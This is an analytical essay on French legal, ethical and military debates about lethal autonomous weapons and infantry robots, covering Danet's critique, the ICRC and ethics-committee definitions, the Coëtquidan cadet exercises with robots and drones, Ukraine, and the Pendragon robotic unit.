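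Danet's 2017 article, *Hawking ou Montesquieu*, sets the physicist Stephen Hawking, who signed the open letter, against Montesquieu, who warned that useless laws weaken necessary ones. The armed robots then in service were all teleoperated or automated, Danet wrote, and existing law covered both kinds. They included the remote-controlled robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in July 2016. The campaigners wanted to ban something that did not exist and that they could not define. "Meaningful human control" had no settled meaning. The open letter's attempt to ban only offensive weapons would also cause endless litigation, because a guard robot that is defensive at the gate is arguably offensive two kilometres down the road.

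The complaint about vagueness applies equally to proportionality and feasible precautions, which Danet wants to keep. States give such terms meaning through practice, manuals and court cases.

His main argument is a dilemma. If AI remains too weak for real autonomy, humans will stay in control and current law is enough. If it becomes more intelligent than soldiers, machines can learn the law and will respect it better. This leaves out the machines that worry people most, which can find and hit a target but can't judge well enough whether they should. It also assumes that an intelligent machine will obey the law, although such a machine may know a rule and still not follow it. The campaign relied too heavily on the claim that no machine could match a human brain's analysis in the foreseeable future. Progress since 2018 has made that forecast look unsafe, but the problem of the blameless commander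 would remain even if the machine rarely made mistakes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law worldwide, took a position between these two in May 2021. It asked states to adopt a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wanted all other autonomous weapons to be limited in targets, duration, area and scale, used only where civilians are absent, and supervised by a human able to intervene in time. Much of this resembles de Boisboissel's conditions, and he too is concerned about unpredictable machines. He and the ICRC disagree about whether a machine may ever select a person as its target, and about whether the limits belong in a treaty or in an army's own rules.

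### Rules inside the weapon

Armies could also build some of these limits into the machine. CREC devoted its February 2018 conference to this approach, "legal and ethics by design", which De Boisboissel had outlined the year before. In its first specification, the army would have to ask for software guard rails and decision records that a user can follow. Engineers would have to respect the same constraints when they trained the neural network.

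Engineers could restrict the guard robot's arc of fire, limit the number of rounds per alarm, lock the trigger at dawn and make the robot hold fire when its sensors disagree. They can test each of these measures before delivery. Surrender is much harder to specify. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, but one who lies still beside his rifle may be wounded, hiding or waiting to shoot. The Defence Ethics Committee gives the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not always judge such cases the same way, because the answer depends on the context, the rules of engagement and small signs. A designer can program the robot to call a human in doubtful cases, but this safeguard fails when the robot makes a wrong classification with high confidence and so does not detect any doubt.

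Design rules also spread responsibility. Whoever sets the confidence level at which the robot may fire has made part of the decision to kill, perhaps years in advance and without knowing where it will happen. The ethics committee therefore wants a formal chain of responsibility that runs from the definition of a weapon through its design and approval to its use. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) likewise accepts that people can exercise control during development, but requires them to do so at every other stage of the weapon's life too.

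### What France has renounced

Parly renewed her promise about killer robots in April 2019, when she said that "Terminator" would not parade on Bastille Day. How much France gave up with this promise depends on how "killer robot" is defined. Claude de Ganay, who co-wrote the 2020 parliamentary report, told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee that states and campaign groups were fighting over words. In *Deus ex machina*, de Rochegonde (2022) also saw these disputes as an obstacle to classifying the weapons.

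The parliamentary report defined a LAWS as a weapon that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Nine months later the ethics committee adopted a much narrower definition, under which a LAWS must be able to change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, and go beyond the framework that humans have set. A weapon that stays within that framework is only partially autonomous (a SALIA), even if the command lets it identify and engage targets for a limited time and in a limited area. The committee's definition would therefore make the guard robot in its firing mode a permissible weapon, although it would be a LAWS under the parliamentary definition.

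The official French definition had also become narrower. The version Danet quoted in 2017 covered machines that moved freely in partly unknown surroundings and aimed and fired without any human validation or supervision. By August 2019, French diplomats in Geneva were adding that the machine must be able to define or alter the framework of its own mission. An unsupervised robot that kept to its mission would have met the first definition but not the second. When the ministry received the committee's opinion, it condemned weapons that could change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set, as the AI news site ActuIA reported, so France has renounced a type of weapon that hardly any general would want.

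The committee's reasons for rejecting LAWS are largely military. Such weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the government freely disposes of the armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law and contradict the honour and dignity of soldiers. The committee supports continued research, partly so that France can defend itself against other countries' LAWS. Its conditions for partially autonomous weapons cover command, risk control, legal compliance, training and technical reliability. For example, only the chain of command may change a mission's targets, and one weapon may not give another a mission outside the initial framework without approval.

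This is close to de Boisboissel's proposal, but the committee is more permissive on two points. He wanted to prohibit self-learning in target selection, whereas the committee asks only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clear. He also required a permanent means of switching off the firing mode, whereas the committee recommends emergency deactivation "if necessary".

The resemblance does not show that CREC influenced the policy. The committee's description of its method mentions meetings with unnamed experts and useful contributions from the military profession and defence think tanks, which may or may not include CREC. The parliamentary report is no better as evidence, since it uses a different definition. The committee's influence on CREC is easier to document. One of the four sessions at the conference held by CREC and the French Red Cross in November 2021 was about the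 committee's conclusions, and CREC later used the committee's term SALIA in its own programmes.

That conference was meant to examine why people reject LAWS so strongly. Its organisers wanted autonomy so that machines could adapt to unknown surroundings and free soldiers from tiring remote control. This is a good argument for letting machines move on their own, but not, by itself, for letting them fire on their own. The conference took place six months after the ICRC, which belongs to the same movement as the French Red Cross, called for binding rules.

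### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Experts met there from 2014, and in December 2016 the member states created a formal group of governmental experts. By late 2018, according to the campaign, 26 states supported a ban and a majority were ready to negotiate a treaty. Russia and the United States were among the few that resisted, and France proposed only a political declaration. The December 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, called this a missed opportunity.

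Bannenberg raised the possibility of negotiating outside the convention instead. Negotiators in any forum would have to attempt the definition that Danet thought impossible. If they chose the French ethics committee's definition, an army could still let the guard robot fire on people by itself within a set time and area, which the ICRC's proposal would prohibit.

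## What robots would change for infantry units

The legal debate concerns weapons that choose their own targets, which are only a small part of what robots could do for soldiers. De Boisboissel's operational work began with those weapons. *Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (de Boisboissel, 2015) considered how armed forces might one day use them, what those forces would gain and which ethical problems they would face, and included several scenarios. He presented the paper at a conference on military technology in Brno in May 2015, two months before the open letter.

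In his 2016 reply to that letter, de Boisboissel noted that even a trained pilot can bear eight times the force of gravity only briefly, which limits what a crewed fighter can do. He described a future pilot directing a squadron of unmanned aircraft, some of which would find targets, some locate them precisely and some carry weapons. If attacked, the pilot could switch selected aircraft to autonomous firing for protection, much as escort ships protect an aircraft carrier. De Boisboissel added that such machines, unlike people, would never tire. He also wanted to forbid anyone to call a machine "ethical", however refined its algorithms, because ethical judgement stays with the commander.

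The UN's disarmament research institute has since published scenarios for the same class of weapons in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). France and eight other governments supported the work.

### A robot in front of the section

De Boisboissel's 2022 essay on infantrymen in robotised combat starts from *Sous le feu* ("Under fire"), a study by the officer Michel Goya that the army put online in 2006 and that officer cadets at Saint-Cyr must read. Goya described how fear and confusion change what soldiers can do. De Boisboissel treats these reactions as constants of infantry history and asks what a robot would change in each.

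Infantry suffer heavy losses when scouting, he writes, because soldiers have to go looking for the enemy and may hit a mine on the way. A robot can go first instead. It can also get a stalled attack moving, since many soldiers under fire wait for something to follow. French infantry advanced behind light FT-17 tanks in 1918 for much the same reason.

Robots could also shoot more accurately. A soldier has to expose himself to aim carefully, so in heavy fighting he often fires quickly and misses. De Boisboissel proposes that the soldier identify the target and order a robot in the exposed position to fire. Other robots could carry packs in street fighting, bring up food and ammunition, take the wounded back and keep watch while the unit rests. The case for using robots for these support tasks is the strongest, because it depends least on any theory of courage.

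He offers one precedent for a robot assault, writing that in December 2015 a Russian unit with six Platform-M and four Argo robots attacked rebel positions in the Syrian province of Latakia. He states the attack as fact but hedges its result, saying the robots "would have" helped to neutralise the positions, and he cites no source for either. The story remains unconfirmed, and later Russian trials in Syria give some reason to doubt it. In 2018 Russian military researchers reported that the Uran-9, a heavier armed robot, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators during those trials.

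De Boisboissel is also critical of robots, observing that they often set a unit's pace in demonstration exercises. Soldiers keep turning round to see whether the robot is still following, and they stop at every stream or wood to make sure it can get across. The unit then waits for the robot to reach its position before starting the next phase, which could make an attack slower than it would be without robots.

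He also thinks that a robot adds nothing to a group's spirit and may damage it. Soldiers under fire bunch together for comfort, which a machine cannot give. In a disorderly retreat, they may leave their protection to the robots and think only of getting away. They will trust a remotely steered robot if the operator is a comrade who shares some of the danger, but not if the operator is safely far away.

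### Who should steer it

De Boisboissel's main proposal, which follows from these observations and from a limit on soldiers' attention, is that units need a "robotic support" team slightly behind the line of contact. According to Goya, a soldier in intense combat can attend to about seven things at most. His weapon, the sights and sounds around him, his orders and the positions of his comrades take up that attention, and he may forget that the robot exists. Someone else must therefore steer it, from a place where staying alive takes less attention. That person should be close to the commander, so that the robots fit the manoeuvre, and close enough to the fighting for the other soldiers to accept him as one of them.

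Seven resembles the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of short-term memory capacity, which he based on laboratory tasks. Later researchers cut that estimate to about four, but the exact number matters little here because a lower one would strengthen the argument.

Much more depends on how much attention the robot needs. Nobody can steer a robot by joystick while taking cover from a machine gun, but a soldier might manage one that follows him unaided. De Boisboissel wants robots to do this, and to stop and back away to a safer position without an order if the soldier jumps into a ditch. As robots get better at this, the case for a separate team to steer them weakens, although someone would still have to coordinate them. He would also let soldiers at the front take over a robot on request, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they may not notice the robot.

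The right distance for the operators is also a guess. They must be far enough back to think and near enough to earn trust, but de Boisboissel gives no figure for either, and there may be no position that satisfies both conditions. He acknowledges the lack of evidence and asks for a study of how people behave under fire with and without robots.

### Cadets, robots and drones at Coëtquidan

CREC had already made a similar comparison in an exercise on 30 and 31 March 2021 with the École militaire interarmes (EMIA), one of the academy's officer schools. According to autoevolution's *Spot Robot Goes Fighting as French Army Deploys It During Exercise*, 80 cadets captured a crossroads, held ground by day and night, and fought in a built-up area. They played each scenario first without robots and then with them. The exercise was larger than the short trials CREC had held with cadets between 2012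 and 2018, which used scouting robots from Nexter, load carriers from Thales and a powered exoskeleton from Safran.

*French Army Tests Robots in Combat Scenarios* (Overt Defense, 2021) lists among the machines tested the dog-like scout Spot, a load carrier, a robot with a shield for advancing troops, and a tracked vehicle with an automatic cannon. One participant told reporters that the robots slowed the cadets down. He also said he was "killed" in a run without a robot but survived when one scouted ahead, according to Popular Airsoft, a hobby site. Spot ran out of battery during one exercise and the cadets had to carry it, Gizmodo Australia reported.

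Both remarks are consistent with the essay, but one cadet's survival is weak evidence. The cadets always did the runs with robots second, when they already knew the ground and the task. Reversing the order for half of them would have helped separate the effect of the robots from the effect of practice.

CREC and the EMIA moved on to drones on 21 and 22 June 2022. CReC Saint-Cyr had announced a report on the exercise for that September. A seven-page account by de Boisboissel appeared in October in the magazine of the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (2022), and seems to have taken the report's place. (CREC's study for GICAT, *DRAGON : Vers une solution française ?*, circulates through the trade association.)

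The cadets designed five scenarios for a section of 24 soldiers against eight opponents. In two of them, the section attacked a mock village, first with drones and then with the defenders having them instead. In the other three, the section defended a fortified base, twice with all the equipment (once at night and once by day) and once by day with two observation drones against an enemy swarm. The equipment included a tethered drone that could watch from 90 metres up, two small observation drones and six more that stood in for attack drones. Expert pilots from the manufacturer, Parrot, flew the small drones under the orders of the section's leaders, because the cadets had no time to learn.

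The attack drones "neutralised" one whole group within seconds while its members sheltered too close together behind a wall. Observation drones performed less well. By day they failed to find attackers who moved under trees or through bracken, and the recognition software on the tethered drone did no better. At night, thermal cameras detected the enemy at the edge of the wood and tracked them all the way in. The tethered drone could be heard from almost 500 metres away, forest cut the radio links, and batteries needed frequent changes.

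Section leaders' habits also limited the use of drones. They used drones as support and preferred to rely on people for assaults, generally leaving out the observation drones even though they could have used them. De Boisboissel blamed a lack of training and doctrine. Doctrine still seems to be missing for ground robots, since *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, from EGE, a French school of economic warfare, recommends that France write one.

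The organisers also compared three swarm attacks on the base, each with six or seven drones. In one the drones advanced together in a line, in another they moved erratically, and in the last they split into three groups. The defenders found the erratic attack hardest to counter because they could not predict where any drone would go. They were very afraid and shot in all directions, which raised the risk of hitting their own side. At a CREC conference in December 2013, two officers from the academy had argued that troops should destroy an enemy robot without hesitation. That rule suits a single robot better than a swarm, which can draw a section's fire on every side and leave the section exposed to the soldiers who follow the drones.

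The exercise does not support De Boisboissel's claim that the effectiveness of swarms is indisputable. The drones counted as weapons only by agreement, so the exercise did not show how many would have missed, failed to explode or lost their signal to jamming. He also reports that the erratic swarm was the easiest to command, but human pilots flew the drones and coordinated among themselves, so this is little evidence of how well software would control a swarm. The stated aim was to measure how drones improve or reduce a section's performance, but none of the five scenarios had both sides fight without drones, and his account gives no casualty counts to compare.

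The exercise is mainly evidence of how inexperienced troops act when drones first appear. CREC and the EMIA planned to run it again in 2023, possibly using air and ground robots together and automating some tasks so that operators would have less to monitor.

### What Ukraine has changed

The war in Ukraine has borne out de Boisboissel's expectations about dangerous routine work. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, which would make ground robotics a priority for the army, cites the growing use of robots in recent conflicts for scouting, supply and support in exposed areas. Other armies are testing the same uses. In Kenya, the British army used two ground robots as forward scouts and linked them to its digital targeting network (Szondy, 2026, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*). French troops tested a load carrier that engineers had designed in a year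 (Boero, 2026, *L'armée de Terre teste un génial robot terrestre conçu en un an*).

His robot assault has also become more plausible. In their July report to the French Senate, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) cite President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026 that robotic systems alone had won a fight for the first time. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had already reported an attack without infantry near Lyptsi in December 2024. Both claims come from one side in a war, and a few successes do not show how often such attacks fail, but the reported attacks are better precedents than Latakia.

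The proposal for a support team holds up less well, because de Boisboissel places the team slightly to the rear, where he considers the threat lower. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones to find and attack people and vehicles many kilometres behind the front, and they treat drone crews as valuable targets. A team that gathered its control stations and antennas next to the commander would let the enemy attack the equipment and the commander together. De Boisboissel anticipated part of this problem in the essay. He writes that a soldier who hears a drone cannot tell whether it is watching, guiding artillery or about to strike, and he expected armies to fight first for control of low-altitude airspace and the radio spectrum.

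France has been slow to prepare for that fight. At the end of 2024 its forces had 31 anti-drone systems and 150 jamming guns, according to *Guerre des drones*, Theatrum Belli's summary of the senators' findings. Troops can still sometimes hide from drones, as they did in the bracken at Coëtquidan. In March 2025 the magazine of the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan cited Ukraine's offensive in the Kursk salient as proof that troops can get round the "transparency" of the battlefield.

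The French army now has specialised robot teams, though nothing shows that it took the idea from de Boisboissel. Army Recognition's *French and US Army Test Drone Swarms and Automated Hives* describes how a robotics section in a Foreign Legion infantry unit launched a drone swarm from an armoured vehicle. In a river trial, a single operator controlled a swarm of the same Parrot models used in the 2022 exercise, according to Army Recognition's *French Army Tests River-Launched Drone Swarm From Engineer Craft*. Software did much of the work that the expert pilots had done.

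### Pendragon

The army's most ambitious project is Pendragon. It is to become the army's first autonomous robotic unit, with a total of 75 drones and ground robots that coordinate to reach a military objective, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*. The demonstrations planned for the minister included automated identification and firing. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027* gives the mix as 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones. Some would carry supplies, and others machine guns or missiles.

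Some of the trials have been held on the academy's grounds since January 2026. The army's partner in them is the defence ministry's AI agency, according to Altair's *Francuzi testują roboty* (2026). CREC has no known part in the project. One of the robots in the trials, the Barakuda, is the model that carried the shield in 2021. The press saw the machines in early July 2026 at Guer, the town next to the academy. Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026) reported that the army insisted Pendragon was the next step after Ukraine's use of robots, not a copy of it.

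De Boisboissel's robots accompany infantrymen, whereas Pendragon's would replace them at the point of contact. According to a summary by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, a lieutenant-colonel on the project told the magazine *Le Point* that about 15 soldiers in the rear would direct the machines, so the army would not have to expose 120 to 130 soldiers to danger. This would remove the problem of overloaded soldiers and much of the worry about cohesion. But each person in the rear would be responsible for about five machines, which is possible only if the machines do a great deal by themselves.

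The ground robots weigh two to three tonnes. They will face the same streams and woods that held up the robots in de Boisboissel's demonstrations, with no infantry to help them across.
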